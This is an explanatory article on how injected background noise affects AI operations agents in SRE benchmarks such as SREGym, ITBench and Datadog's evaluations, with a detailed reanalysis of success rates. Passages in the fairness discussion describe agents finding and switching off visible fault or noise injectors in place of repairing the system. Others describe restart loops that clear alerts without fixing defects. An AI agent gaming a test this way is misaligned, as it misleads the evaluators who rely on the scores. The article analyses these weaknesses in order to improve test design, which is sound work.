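# How background noise in test environments changes AI agents' results on operations tasks

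## What is background noise in a test of an operations agent?

Background noise, in a test of an AI agent for computer operations, is a set of small, harmless disturbances that the test's designers deliberately add to a running system. These disturbances are unrelated to the failure that the agent must find and repair. The agent consists of a language model that uses tools in repeated steps and the software that runs the model. Its task is site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping deployed software services running. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) divides that work into detecting failures, diagnosing their causes, and mitigating them, which means returning the service to its expected state.

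Suppose customers of an online shop can no longer add anything to their carts. The shop is made up of microservices, which are small separate programs that call one another over a network. One serves the web pages, another keeps the carts, and others handle payment, shipping and the product catalogue. They run on Kubernetes, an open-source platform that starts each program in a container, an isolated package of the program and the files it needs. Kubernetes wraps containers in units called pods and replaces a pod that crashes. Engineers inspect and change the system with kubectl, the platform's command-line tool.

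The front end, the program that serves the pages, reads the cart service's address from an environment variable, a named setting it receives when it starts. That variable is missing, so calls to the cart fail, even though Kubernetes lists every pod as running. While the agent searches for the cause, an unrelated container restarts and the network briefly slows.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for SRE agents, includes the missing variable as one of its 90 problems. In the May 2026 preprint's sketch of this case, memory pressure is the distraction. The software can also add restarts of unrelated pods and network delays. Some of the agents tested followed a wrong lead.

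An engineer or an agent sees all this only through telemetry, the data that a running system emits. Metrics are numbers over time, such as memory use. Logs are lines of text that programs write, and traces follow a single request from one service to the next. In the shop, the useful evidence is in the traces, which show cart calls failing among healthy pods, but the restarted container may well be easier to notice in the telemetry.

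Both research groups take their terms from older literature on dependable computing. A fault is the root cause, in this case the missing variable. It produces errors, which are abnormal behaviour inside the system, in this case calls that have no address to go to. A failure occurs when errors spread far enough for users to notice. Jha and colleagues point out that some errors are transient and have no effect on the system as a whole. Background noise is made up of events of this kind. For example, a pod crashes and a few requests drop, but Kubernetes starts a replacement and no customer notices.

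### What counts as noise

Clark and colleagues define noise as transient, self-recovering disturbances of low impact that are not the root cause of the failure. A practical way to check whether a disturbance is self-recovering is to see if it goes away without intervention. The crashed pod is self-recovering because it comes back on its own, whereas the missing variable stays missing until somebody restores it.

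The clause about the root cause is necessary because a passing disturbance can set off a lasting failure. In one SREGym problem, a hotel-booking application has a very short time limit for calls between services (50 milliseconds) and allows 30 retries per call. The test sends it 3,000 requests a second and then briefly puts the processor under stress. Calls time out together, the services retry them together, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the stress has ended. Engineers call this a metastable failure. The benchmark also includes brief stress on a machine among its types of noise. Whether an event is noise therefore depends on its part in the incident, so an agent cannot sort signals by type alone. It has to work out which ones are connected to the problems users are having.

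The definition was looser elsewhere. In a short demonstration paper, also from May 2026 and also called *SREGym*, Clark and colleagues describe noises simply as faults that are not root causes of the incident. Their list of noise injectors there includes "zombie" resources, stale leftovers that do not clear themselves up. The narrower definition suits measurement better. An agent that correctly ignores self-recovering noise leaves nothing broken behind it, whereas an agent that ignores a stale resource has arguably left some work undone. (The looser usage also explains why the papers sometimes call noises "low-impact faults". "Fault" on its own normally means the defect behind the failure under test.)

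A second real fault does not count as noise, even when it is minor, because the agent has to repair it rather than leave it alone. Another SREGym problem puts two faults into a social-network application. A wrong port number disables the service that handles user identities, so users' requests fail. A scheduling error also keeps a monitoring tool from starting, which no user would notice. The agent should fix the port first, but it also has to fix the scheduling error, because the monitoring tool will not start by itself.

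Some misleading clues were in the application before the designers added any noise. In the preprint's sketch of the missing-variable case, an agent focuses on a suspicious 20-mebibyte memory limit in the product catalogue, and the sketch labels the low memory as noise. In the November 2026 version of the paper, Clark and colleagues give low memory limits in containers as an example of something already in the application. Such oddities are present with or without added noise, so they cannot by themselves explain a difference in agents' results between the two conditions.

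Statisticians also use "noise" to mean run-to-run variation, where the same agent gets different results on the same task with no disturbance added. Jha and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ten times on each of their scenarios. It diagnosed one scenario in eight of the ten runs, another in six and another in only one. They attribute the differences to minor changes in the live telemetry, which alter the text that the model generates.

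The other is random error in measurement, especially in the grader, the program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. Clark and colleagues had a human expert and several language models grade the same 100 diagnoses. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model they use as grader, agreed with the expert on 95 percent of them, and GPT-5.4 on 85 percent. Run-to-run variation and grading error would affect the score even if the system the agent investigates had no background noise.

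### How a test works

Clark and colleagues describe a problem as four components, P = (E, I, F, O). E is the environment, a running application with its databases, Kubernetes controllers and simulated user traffic. I is the interface, the tools the agent uses to query metrics, logs and traces and to run kubectl commands. F is the set of faults that the designers inject, which may include noises. O is the set of graders, which the paper calls oracles, one for the diagnosis and one for the mitigation.

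An environment of this kind is live, so the agent can probe it, change it and watch what happens next. Other tests use a snapshot, a stored record of a system's telemetry, which allows diagnosis but no repair. Clark and colleagues object that a snapshot reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs. This objection is especially strong when there is noise, because an agent limited to a recorded period can't wait to see whether a disturbance passes, or change something and look again.

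Once the fault is in place, the agent has 30 minutes. It investigates and submits a diagnosis in ordinary language, then repairs the system and submits again to signal that it has finished. The framework does not reveal whether the diagnosis was right, so an agent that blamed the restarted container will base its repair on that diagnosis unless later evidence leads it to a different one.

A language model grades the diagnosis against a description of the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, three for each of three dimensions. Localization asks whether the agent named the component where the fault began. Characterization concerns the mechanism and its details, such as which variable is missing. Scope concerns whether the agent blamed too many components or too few. The score for dimension k, written s_k, is the share of its questions that get a yes, and the total is the equally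 weighted sum

S = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3.

A diagnosis passes if S is at least 7/9, or seven yes answers out of nine. An agent that fails a whole dimension can reach at most 6/9, so it cannot pass.

Under this scoring, an agent can pass the diagnosis even if noise partly misled it. An agent that names the variable but also blames the restarted container loses the question about blaming uninvolved components, and perhaps others. It can still pass if it loses no more than two questions in total. An agent that blames the container and misses the variable will fail, because it has both the place and the mechanism wrong.

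A program grades the mitigation by checking the actual state of the system and its applications, not the agent's account of what it did. A run counts as an end-to-end success if both the diagnosis and the mitigation succeed. To study noise, researchers run the same tasks without injected disturbances (the clean condition) and with them (the noisy condition).

### From quiet systems to noisy ones

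Test environments used live systems before they included noise. *Building AI Agents for Autonomous Clouds*, a paper setting out a vision for the field, proposed a prototype called AIOpsLab that would deploy an application, inject faults and have an agent work on the faulty system. Earlier benchmarks had mostly offered fixed data sets or questions. Chen, Shetty and colleagues described a working framework in *AIOpsLab*, a 2024 preprint, and Chen and colleagues published it at the MLSys conference in 2025.

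AIOpsLab splits an incident into separate detection, localization, root-cause analysis and mitigation tasks. In a typical localization problem, the framework misconfigures a port in a social-network application of 28 microservices, and the agent passes if it exactly names the affected service, which was hard even for the models of the time. The best GPT-4 agent in the preprint detected 86 percent of the faults, but no agent identified more than 14 percent of the root causes.

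Chen and colleagues wrote that people can reliably ignore irrelevant information, but that the same information can distract agents and hurt their performance. They concluded that agents needed a simpler interface, and gave them a short list of documented actions. SREGym's designers later put irrelevant events into their test because of the same concern. The AIOpsLab preprint also describes a difficulty level with several simultaneous faults, related or not, but these are not transient disturbances, and agents are meant to identify and analyse them.

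IBM and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign followed with ITBench in February 2025. Jha and colleagues studied 105 real incidents in IBM's own online services and rebuilt several of the patterns they found. In the version published later that year, they reported that agents resolved 11.4 percent of the SRE scenarios. Scores have risen since then. A write-up on Hugging Face gives 47 percent for the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, on *ITBench-AA*, a version of the benchmark made by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because *ITBench-AA* uses offline snapshots and requires agents only to identify the cause.

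One of ITBench's stated design principles is to ensure determinism. Before an agent may start, the framework checks that the application is running correctly and that the alerts specified in the scenario have fired. Some scenarios inject several faults, which causes a flood of alerts that the agent must put in order. ITBench also lets users withhold part of the telemetry, since by its estimate only about a fifth of real applications have tracing switched on. Both features make the agent's work harder, but neither is background noise, because the alert floods come from real faults and withholding telemetry removes evidence without adding false leads.

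SREGym came out in May 2026, mostly from the same university, and describes AIOpsLab and ITBench as its predecessors and as its authors' own prior work. Of its 90 problems, 34 come directly from those two benchmarks. SREGym's new feature is that noise is part of the framework rather than of any one problem. The software injects disturbances on a schedule while the agent works, so the same problem can run with or without them. Clark and colleagues note that the makers of two commercial products, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0, reported SREGym results at release.

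The designers thought the quiet setting was unlike production and too easy for current agents. Clark and colleagues write that earlier benchmarks mostly inject "a single fault" into "a clean environment". Their own results give some support to the second complaint. An agent called Stratus, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired 83 percent of the problems taken from the older benchmarks when no noise was present. The two complaints are separate, because a disturbance can make a test harder without making it more like production.

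The best figures on realism come from the background section of *ITBench*. Jha and colleagues cite an estimate that a new cluster at Google has about a thousand machine failures a year, or nearly three a day, along with thousands of disk failures. They add that large systems undergo hundreds to thousands of configuration changes daily, and that engineers struggle every day to sort urgent alerts from false ones. This is good evidence that something unrelated is often going wrong somewhere in a large system, but it doesn't show how many such events an engineer meets while working on one incident, or how much they resemble the real fault.

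## How do designers add noise and keep the task fair?

Designers cannot work out how much noise to put into a test, or what kind, from the failure rates that Jha and colleagues cite. They have made those choices in different ways. SREGym disturbs the running system while the agent works. Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, tests its agent on recorded incidents and now includes more of the surrounding system in each record. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the text that an agent receives from users and tools.

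Any of these methods can change the task in ways other than adding noise. The gap between an agent's clean and noisy scores measures the effect of noise only if the task is otherwise the same. Comparing agents also requires giving them similar noise.

### Disturbing a running system

SREGym has three noise injectors. One pauses or restarts pods unrelated to the fault. A paused pod doesn't answer requests, so the programs that call it record time-outs and errors. A restarted pod works as before, but an agent that lists the pods in Kubernetes will see that it started recently.

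Another injector delays network packets or drops some of them. Request traces then show slow or failed calls between two healthy programs. The remaining injector puts a heavy load on one of the cluster's machines. Many pods share a machine, so several services may slow down together. Engineers use the term "noisy neighbour" for a workload that takes resources from others on its machine.

Chaos Mesh, an open-source tool, can disturb a Kubernetes system on purpose for a set time. In the process described by KubeDojo's *Module 1.2*, a training page on the tool, a user submits a short file describing the disturbance, and a controller passes the order to a helper program on the right machine. The helper enters the target pod's isolated environment and makes a change, such as altering its network settings, then undoes it when the time runs out. According to Chaos Mesh's own site, users can pick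 the targets by label and restrict the experiment to approved parts of the cluster.

Clark and colleagues list Chaos Mesh among the tools they use, but don't say whether it produces the noise. They object to using such tools to create the fault under test. A chaos tool creates a symptom, such as dropped packets, without an underlying defect, so the only possible repair is to stop the tool. That is an advantage for background noise, because the agent has nothing to repair and the system recovers when the tool stops.

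In the published evaluation, the software picked two noise patterns at random every five minutes and ran each for two minutes. An agent that uses its full 30 minutes can face up to twelve disturbances. Clark and colleagues do not state whether the two patterns overlap. Noise is present 40 percent of the time if they run together and 80 percent if they run one after the other. Either way, the agent gets quiet periods to check whether an odd signal has gone away. A fast agent may submit its diagnosis before the second pair begins.

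The framework, rather than each individual problem, runs this schedule. For example, the Python class that defines the wrong-port problem names the application, describes the true cause in words, sets up the two graders and calls the fault injector, but contains no noise. The fault and the graders therefore stay the same in both conditions, and researchers can change the noise for every problem at once.

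Clark and colleagues also give the technical reason that noise has to run alongside the fault, the agent and the graders, so something must coordinate their timing. SREGym uses a single Python service for this. ITBench relies on Ansible playbooks, which are files that list set-up steps for a program to carry out. Clark and colleagues argue that playbooks leave the timing to improvised scripts that are hard to control and reproduce.

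General-purpose noise has a drawback, which is that it isn't tailored to any particular problem. A random disturbance may be so remote from the fault that no competent engineer would connect the two, or so close that it interferes with the fault itself. The demonstration paper by Clark and colleagues describes a more flexible arrangement, in which a problem's author can also specify noise. An author could use this to plant a red herring.

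SREGym also hides its injection software from the agent by keeping it behind a proxy, an intermediary that the agent cannot see. Clark and colleagues point out that the fault injectors in AIOpsLab and ITBench run as identifiable pods, so an agent can find the injector and switch it off instead of repairing the system. Hiding the injectors also matters for noise, because a visible injector would reveal which disturbances are artificial, and the agent could ignore them without working out whether they were related to the users' problem.

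The two SREGym papers list different kinds of noise:

| Mechanism | What it imitates | Which paper lists it as noise |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or restart unrelated pods | Short pod failures | Evaluation paper |
| Delay or drop network packets | Slow or uneven network | Evaluation paper |
| Load a machine's resources | Noisy neighbours | Evaluation paper |
| Write noise into logs or metrics | Unreliable telemetry | Demonstration paper |
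| Create "zombie" resources | Expired or stale leftovers | Demonstration paper |
| Schedule periodic maintenance | Expected changes in the cluster | Demonstration paper |

Judging by its list of injectors, the evaluation used none of the three kinds of noise in the demonstration paper. It may not have used every injector on its own list either. In their limitations section, Clark and colleagues describe the injected noise as pod crashes and resource stress and do not mention network delays. The published scores were therefore measured under two or three kinds of noise.

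The missing kinds of noise would have tested other skills. Noise written directly into the logs doesn't affect the system, so an agent that checks the system itself finds nothing wrong. Engineers usually know about planned maintenance in advance, but an agent without the maintenance calendar has to infer it from the pattern of restarts.

### Widening a snapshot

Datadog's agent, Bits Investigation, looks for the causes of production incidents. The company tests it on replayable cases built from past incidents. Barton describes the process in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, a vendor's post about its own system.

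Each case has two parts. The ground truth states the cause of the incident, for example that Kubernetes killed a pod because it ran out of memory. The snapshot preserves the signals that were available at the time by storing queries that lead to the relevant telemetry, such as a pod's memory use, its logs and recent deployments, rather than the raw data. The agent works from the snapshot and never sees the ground truth.

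At first, Datadog's engineers made the cases by hand from the company's own alerts. Later they began building them from customers' comments on the agent's investigations. The agent, Bits, now drafts the causal chain from the first alert to the underlying cause, and people review the drafts with low confidence scores.

The early snapshots held only the signals tied directly to the cause. Barton compares this to an open-book exam in which the student gets only the relevant pages. The agent looked more accurate on these cases than it was in real investigations, so the team widened the snapshots. The software now starts from the causal chain and adds related components, even if they played no direct part in the failure. A component may be added because it belongs to the same platform or team, shares a monitor, or just has a similar name.

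In the online shop, the causal chain would link the front end to the cart service. A wider snapshot might add the checkout service, which the same team maintains, and an old program that also has "cart" in its name. These are good red herrings because a human engineer might suspect them too. SREGym uses randomly chosen disturbances, whereas Datadog's method adds components that are close to the real failure.

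The method also keeps whatever was already happening nearby instead of creating disturbances, which makes the noise authentic but gives the designers less control over it. An error in a neighbouring service may be brief, or it may be a lasting defect that somebody ought to fix. SREGym's narrower definition counts only the brief errors as noise.

A team has to decide early how wide a snapshot should be, because telemetry expires and nobody can reconstruct it. When Datadog's engineers realised that their early cases were too narrow, they had to discard many and generate wider ones. The pass rate fell by roughly 11 percent and the number of cases by 35 percent.

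The fall in the pass rate combines the effect of noise with the effect of changing the set of cases. Suppose the agent passed 70 of 100 narrow cases. If 35 cases disappear and the agent had passed 30 of those, it passes 40 of the remaining 65, or 61.5 percent. That is a relative fall of about 12 percent, even with no red herrings added. If the lost cases were mostly hard ones, the true effect of noise was larger than the reported fall. Running the same agent on narrow and wide versions of the same incidents would isolate the effect of noise, but Barton reports no such comparison.

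Barton also does not say whether the 11% fall is relative or in percentage points, and gives no starting rate. If the starting rate were 70%, a relative fall would leave about 62%, and a fall in percentage points would leave 59%.

Barton writes that the wider cases made the tests predictive of the agent's behavior in production, but gives no numbers. The admission that the earlier tests made the agent look better than it was is easier to believe, because a company has little to gain from inventing it. It supports the idea that leaving out irrelevant material makes a test too easy, though it doesn't show by how much.

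### Noise written by a language model

Wang and colleagues' agents handle flight reservations, deliveries and retail orders, or answer questions by searching, but none of them repairs a computer system. The noise cut the accuracy of the 24 models they tested by 20.8 percent on average. Their method is relevant to operations agents because a language model could rewrite the output of kubectl in the same way, and because they formally require tasks to be solvable.

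The designers labelled logs of real exchanges between users and agents and counted how often each problem occurred, to identify kinds of noise that were both common and harmful. Some come from users, who may give vague or contradictory instructions or go off topic. Others come from tools. A call may fail, or the reply may be incomplete, false, misleading or full of useless detail.

A language model then writes noise of these kinds into the agent's input. How much harm the noise does depends on the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it works under. Wang and colleagues search for the prompt that does the most harm while leaving the task solvable:

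θ∗ = arg max_θ L_deg(A_ref, G(x; θ)), subject to I_solvable(G(x; θ)) = 1.

Here x is the text the agent would normally receive at one step, either a user's instruction or a tool's reply. G is the language model that generates the noise, and its parameters stay fixed. The search changes only θ, the system prompt for G. G(x; θ) is the noisy version of x that G writes when its prompt is θ.

A_ref is the reference agent, a strong model such as OpenAI's o3, on which the researchers try out the noise. L_deg measures how much the noise worsens the reference agent's performance. I_solvable equals 1 if the task is still solvable with the noisy text and 0 otherwise. The expression "arg max" gives θ∗, the value of θ that makes L_deg as large as possible.

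In each round of the search, the researchers try a prompt, measure how much it lowers the reference agent's performance, and revise it to lower performance further without making the task impossible. The formula as written covers a single input x, but a prompt that has to work for every task must do well across many inputs, so L_deg is presumably an average over them.

After the search, Wang and colleagues freeze the prompt and use it for every agent. They reason that noise that reliably disrupts a very capable agent will tend to be hard for others too. Using a single prompt prevents the unfairness of tuning the noise separately against each agent. But o3 is also one of the 24 models in the evaluation, so if it served as the reference agent, it faced noise designed around its own weaknesses.

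The same prompt also doesn't guarantee the same noise, although Wang and colleagues describe the conditions as identical for all agents. The model rewrites a tool's reply, and that reply depends on what the agent asked for, so two agents that take different routes through a task will read different noise.

Searching for the most harmful prompt also changes what a score measures. SREGym's random schedule tests how an agent copes with ordinary noise at a fixed rate, while AgentNoiseBench tests how it copes with noise optimised to mislead a strong model. Optimised noise would probably cause larger drops in score on the same tasks, but the size of a drop doesn't show how often such noise occurs in practice.

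The weakest part of the method is the solvability condition. Wang and colleagues require the noise to preserve whatever a valid solution depends on, but they do not explain how they check it. One of their own examples appears to break the rule. A traveller asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. The airline's tool would normally reply that the reservation is in economy class and includes one bag. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues show five noisy replies:

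| Kind of noise | What the reply contains | Can the agent still find the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant information | One bag, plus timestamps, a log number and a debugging field | Yes |
| Incomplete response | One bag, but no cabin class | Yes |
| Misleading signal | One bag, plus a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags free | Yes |
| Execution failure | An error stating that the reservation service is unavailable | Only if a later call succeeds |
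| Erroneous output | First class, three bags | Not from this reply |

A careful agent can cope with the extra fields, the missing cabin class and the misleading note. But the erroneous reply replaces the fact the traveller asked for, so an agent that trusts its tool will answer "three" and fail. Even a careful agent would fail unless another source gives the right number.

Wang and colleagues also propose a stricter definition of success. They give each step of a run a 1 if it is consistent with the task and a 0 if the noise misled the agent. They then multiply all these values by a 1 or 0 for the final outcome, so one bad step fails the whole run even if the final answer is right.

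This rule screens out agents that reach the right answer by luck, but it suits operations work poorly. Engineers routinely follow a lead and drop it when it explains nothing. In SREGym, an agent that investigates a restarted pod, sees that the failure persists and then repairs the right component still passes the mitigation. SREGym's rule seems fairer, since users care mainly about whether the service comes back.

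### Conditions for a fair comparison

The three methods and their weak spots suggest five conditions that noise should meet. The shop with the missing cart address can show what goes wrong when a designer breaks each one.

The task has to stay solvable. To repair the shop, an agent must be able to see that the front end lacks the cart's address and then restore it. It can do neither if the noise blocks kubectl for the whole run. Suppose an agent solves six out of ten problems in the clean condition and the noise makes two of those six impossible. Its score falls from 60 to 40 percent even if it ignores every distraction, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the noise had misled it. Designers can check that the task is still solvable by running a scripted repair under the noise and confirming that the graders accept it. Widening a snapshot is unlikely to make the task unsolvable, because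 it only adds material.

Noise must also leave the true cause unchanged, since the grader compares each diagnosis with an answer that the designers wrote beforehand. If the noise overloads the cart service so badly that it stays down, both the original fault and the overload prevent customers from using their carts. An agent that reports the overload has found a real cause, but the grader marks it wrong.

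This kind of problem could arise in SREGym. In its hotel-booking problem, brief processor stress sets off the storm of retries, and one of the noise types closely resembles that stress. An agent might end the storm by restarting the services and then turn to the risky settings behind it. If the noise occurs before the agent fixes those settings, the storm may return, and the agent may conclude that it was on the wrong track. The noise would then be helping to cause the failure. Clark and colleagues do not describe a rule that excludes this combination.

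Interference can also make a task easier. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that only restarts pods can clear the alert in 8 of 18 ITBench mitigation problems without fixing the defect. If a noise injector restarted the affected pod in a test like that, an agent could pass without doing anything.

Datadog's wider snapshots do not change the cause, but they require a more complete answer key, because an agent that can see more components is more likely to find a real contributing cause that the key omits.

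The noise must also end by itself. If a heavy load on one of the shop's machines never ends, an agent can restore the cart's address and still leave customers with requests that fail. To pass the mitigation, it would have to remove the load as well. Only the noisy condition would require this second repair, so a lower score there could reflect either the extra work or confusion caused by the noise.

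SREGym's two-minute limit largely meets this condition, although a disturbance may still be under way when the grader takes its readings. The stale resources in the demonstration paper do not meet it. Recorded incidents have a less obvious problem, because the agent never sees the end of a disturbance that outlasted the recording. In AgentNoiseBench, the "service unavailable" reply is fair only if the service comes back when the agent tries again.

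Agents should not be able to detect the noise injector. If the shop's list of pods includes one named "noise-injector", an agent that notices it can delete it, or look up its targets and disregard them. That agent then works in a nearly clean environment while its competitors work in a noisy one, so the scores partly reflect which agents spotted the injector. Hiding the pod may not be enough, because disturbances that always last exactly two minutes are recognisable. SREGym's code is public, so developers could build that knowledge into an agent. Varying the length of the disturbances would make this harder.

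Finally, researchers need to record the random seed and noise schedule of every run. A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, and reusing it reproduces those choices. Suppose the noise restarts the shop's currency service, away from the carts, during agent A's run. During agent B's run, it restarts the cart service just as B begins to look there. If A passes and B fails, nobody can tell whether A is better at ignoring noise or had easier noise. With a recorded schedule, researchers could rerun A with B's noise to find out.

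Clark and colleagues report how often the disturbances came and how long they lasted, but not the seeds or the schedules of individual runs. Each agent attempted 90 problems three times in each condition, for a total of 270 runs per condition. Random differences in the disturbances should largely average out over that many runs, so the omission does limited harm to the overall averages. But an agent's result on a single problem comes from only three runs, and may depend heavily on the disturbances that happened to occur in them.

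In a live system, noise generated from the same seed can have different effects from run to run. Restarting a pod, for example, may affect an untouched system differently from one the agent has reconfigured, so researchers also need a log of what happened and when. For AgentNoiseBench, they would have to save the noisy text, because the frozen prompt can produce different wording each time. Datadog's snapshots have an advantage here because every version of the agent can face the same red herrings in the same incident.

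## How far do success rates on operations tasks fall under noise?

SREGym's evaluation provides the most direct evidence because it covers the same problems with and without background noise. Clark and colleagues tested four pairs of agent and model, with 270 runs per pair in each condition, for a total of 2,160 runs.

Two of the pairs use Stratus, an agent that researchers built for SRE. It filters the telemetry before the language model receives it, and it can undo a repair that did not work and try another. One version runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The other two pairs use general coding agents that read the raw telemetry. Anthropic's Claude Code also runs on Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex runs on GPT-5.4.

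The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded, first in the clean condition and then in the noisy one.

| Agent and model | Diagnosis | Mitigation | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 → 51.5 | 78.5 → 61.1 | 54.8 → 39.6 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 → 38.1 | 40.4 → 41.9 | 27.4 → 26.7 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 → 62.6 | 75.6 → 76.3 | 60.7 → 53.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 63.7 → 61.9 | 53.3 → 45.9 |

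All four pairs diagnosed fewer failures correctly under noise. Three of them lost 10 or 11 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of their correct diagnoses. Replacing Sonnet 4.6 with the weaker Kimi K2.5 in Stratus, without noise, lowers the diagnosis rate by 21 points, about twice as much as SREGym's noise did for those three pairs.

The three pairs' rates of correct diagnosis fell by 14 to 16 percent relative to their clean scores. Datadog saw a smaller fall of roughly 11 percent after widening its snapshots. The average fall was larger, at 20.8 percent, in AgentNoiseBench, whose designers searched for the most harmful noise. The three tests' tasks differ too much for this order to mean much, but the effect was not negligible in any of them.

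Stratus with Kimi K2.5 is the exception, as its diagnosis rate fell by only 2.3 points, or six runs out of 270. This small drop doesn't make it the most robust of the four pairs, because noise can only spoil diagnoses that would otherwise have been right, and this pair got most of them wrong even without noise. The failures it did diagnose may also have been those with the clearest evidence, which a passing disturbance would be least likely to hide, but this is a guess. A difference of six runs could also be chance.

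### A change in the ranking

In the clean condition, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 ranks second end-to-end at 54.8 percent, just ahead of Codex at 53.3 percent. Under noise they swap places, with Codex at 45.9 percent and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 at 39.6 percent. Claude Code stays first and Stratus with Kimi K2.5 stays last.

Stratus's lead without noise was tiny. Converted from percentages to runs, it had 148 successes to Codex's 144. Under noise, Codex had 124 and Stratus 107. Noise therefore separated two agents that had been nearly level, rather than overturning a clear result. The change still matters to a buyer, who might have picked Stratus on the clean scores because it uses far fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. Under noise, that choice would mean about six fewer successes in every hundred incidents.

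Stratus also loses its lead in mitigation. It has the highest mitigation rate in the clean environment, which Clark and colleagues credit to its ability to undo and retry, but it comes third under noise, with two fewer successful repairs than Codex and 41 fewer than Claude Code. The ranking by diagnosis is the same in both environments. A test that scored only diagnosis, as tests on snapshots do, would have shown the general fall in scores but missed every other difference between the clean and noisy results.

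Inside Stratus, noise also roughly halves Sonnet 4.6's lead over Kimi K2.5, from 27 points end-to-end in the clean condition to 13 in the noisy one. A team that compared the two models only in a quiet environment would overestimate how much the more capable one helps under noise.

### Mitigation compared with diagnosis

Clark and colleagues summarise these results by saying that mitigation is more robust than diagnosis under noise. This is true of three pairs. Claude Code and Stratus with Kimi K2.5 made slightly more successful repairs with noise, and Codex made slightly fewer. Together, the three pairs repaired the system in 485 runs without noise and 486 with it.

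The summary is wrong about Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, which lost 17.4 points in mitigation and 10 in diagnosis. It made 212 successful repairs in the clean condition and 165 in the noisy one. This pair accounts for nearly all of the effect of noise on mitigation in this experiment. The average fall in mitigation across the four pairs, about four points, does not describe any of them well.

There is good reason to expect mitigation to hold up better under noise, because an agent that has wrongly blamed the restarted container in the online shop can still correct itself during the repair and restore the missing variable. The run still counts as an end-to-end failure because the diagnosis was wrong, even though the repair restored the customers' carts.

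Clark and colleagues found this kind of recovery in the agents' records. They also found agents that recognised a familiar symptom and applied a remedy that happened to work, without understanding the cause. In the clean condition, between 22 and 62 percent of runs with a wrong diagnosis still ended in a successful repair, depending on the pair, compared with between 68 and 89 percent of runs with a correct diagnosis.

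### Where the lost repairs went

Noise can reduce the number of failures an agent repairs in two ways. The agent may diagnose fewer failures correctly, which leads to fewer repairs because agents repair misdiagnosed failures less often. Or it may become worse at repairing failures, whether or not it diagnosed them correctly. The published figures are enough to separate the two effects.

Let D stand for a correct diagnosis and M for a successful mitigation. P(M | D) is the share of correctly diagnosed runs that end in a repair, and P(M | not D) is the same share for misdiagnosed runs. The overall rate of mitigation is then

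P(M) = P(D) × P(M | D) + P(not D) × P(M | not D).

For Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 in the clean condition, P(D) is 0.615, and the two repair rates are 0.892 and, by coincidence, also 0.615. This gives

0.615 × 0.892 + 0.385 × 0.615 = 0.785,

which matches the 78.5 percent in the table. Under noise, P(D) falls to 0.515 and the repair rates fall to 0.770 and 0.443:

0.515 × 0.770 + 0.485 × 0.443 = 0.611.

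To find out how much of the fall comes from diagnosis alone, one can combine the noisy diagnosis rate with the clean repair rates:

0.515 × 0.892 + 0.485 × 0.615 = 0.758.

Worse diagnosis by itself would have lowered mitigation from 78.5 to 75.8 percent. That is less than 3 of the 17.4 points. The other 14.6 points come from the lower repair rates, and both groups of runs contribute. (Starting from the noisy repair rates instead attributes 3.3 points to diagnosis, so the order of the calculation hardly matters.)

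More surprisingly, noise also made Stratus worse at repairing failures that it had diagnosed correctly. Without noise, it failed to repair 18 of 166 such failures. With noise, it failed to repair 32 of 139, about double the rate. These failed repairs account for about 6 of the 15 percentage points that Stratus lost end-to-end. Misdiagnosis cannot explain them, because the agent had already named the right cause. Clark and colleagues report that Stratus often ran out of time under noise, which would hurt repairs whether or not the diagnosis was correct.

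Claude Code, which runs on the same model as Stratus, also lost 27 correct diagnoses over 270 runs. But its repair rates rose slightly, from 0.836 to 0.858 after a correct diagnosis and from 0.541 to 0.604 after a wrong one. If they had stayed at their clean levels, its worse diagnosis would have lowered mitigation by 3.0 points, almost the same as for Stratus. The higher repair rates added 3.7 points, so mitigation ended up 0.7 points higher than without noise.

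The same calculation for all four pairs gives the following changes in mitigation, in percentage points:

| Agent and model | Due to fewer correct diagnoses | Due to changed repair rates | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | −2.8 | −14.6 | −17.4 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | −1.0 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | −3.0 | +3.7 | +0.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | −4.5 | +2.6 | −1.8 |

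(The Codex row is out by a tenth because of rounding.)

The values in the first column are small for every pair because the effect of worse diagnosis on mitigation equals the fall in the diagnosis rate multiplied by the gap between the two repair rates. In the clean condition, that gap ranges from 28 points for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 to 46 for Stratus with Kimi K2.5. If both repair rates stay the same, a 10-point fall in the diagnosis rate therefore lowers the mitigation rate by only about 3 to 5 points. Some of the robustness that Clark and colleagues describe results from this arithmetic. It would appear even if agents never noticed that noise had misled them, because they repair many failures even after a wrong diagnosis.

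### Did noise make Claude Code better at repairs?

Noise probably does not help any of the agents repair systems, despite the positive numbers in the second column. Noise changes which runs belong to which group, so the two repair rates can both rise even when an agent repairs exactly the same failures as before.

Claude Code's figures show how both repair rates can rise without any extra repairs. In the clean condition, it repaired 164 of 196 correctly diagnosed failures (84 percent) and 40 of 74 misdiagnosed ones (54 percent). Suppose noise makes the agent misdiagnose 27 of the 196, but it still repairs 19 of those 27 (70 percent). Moving these runs to the misdiagnosed group raises the rate for correct diagnoses to 145 of 169 (86 percent), because their repair rate is below that group's average, and raises the rate for misdiagnoses to 59 of 101 (58 percent), because it is above that group's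 average.

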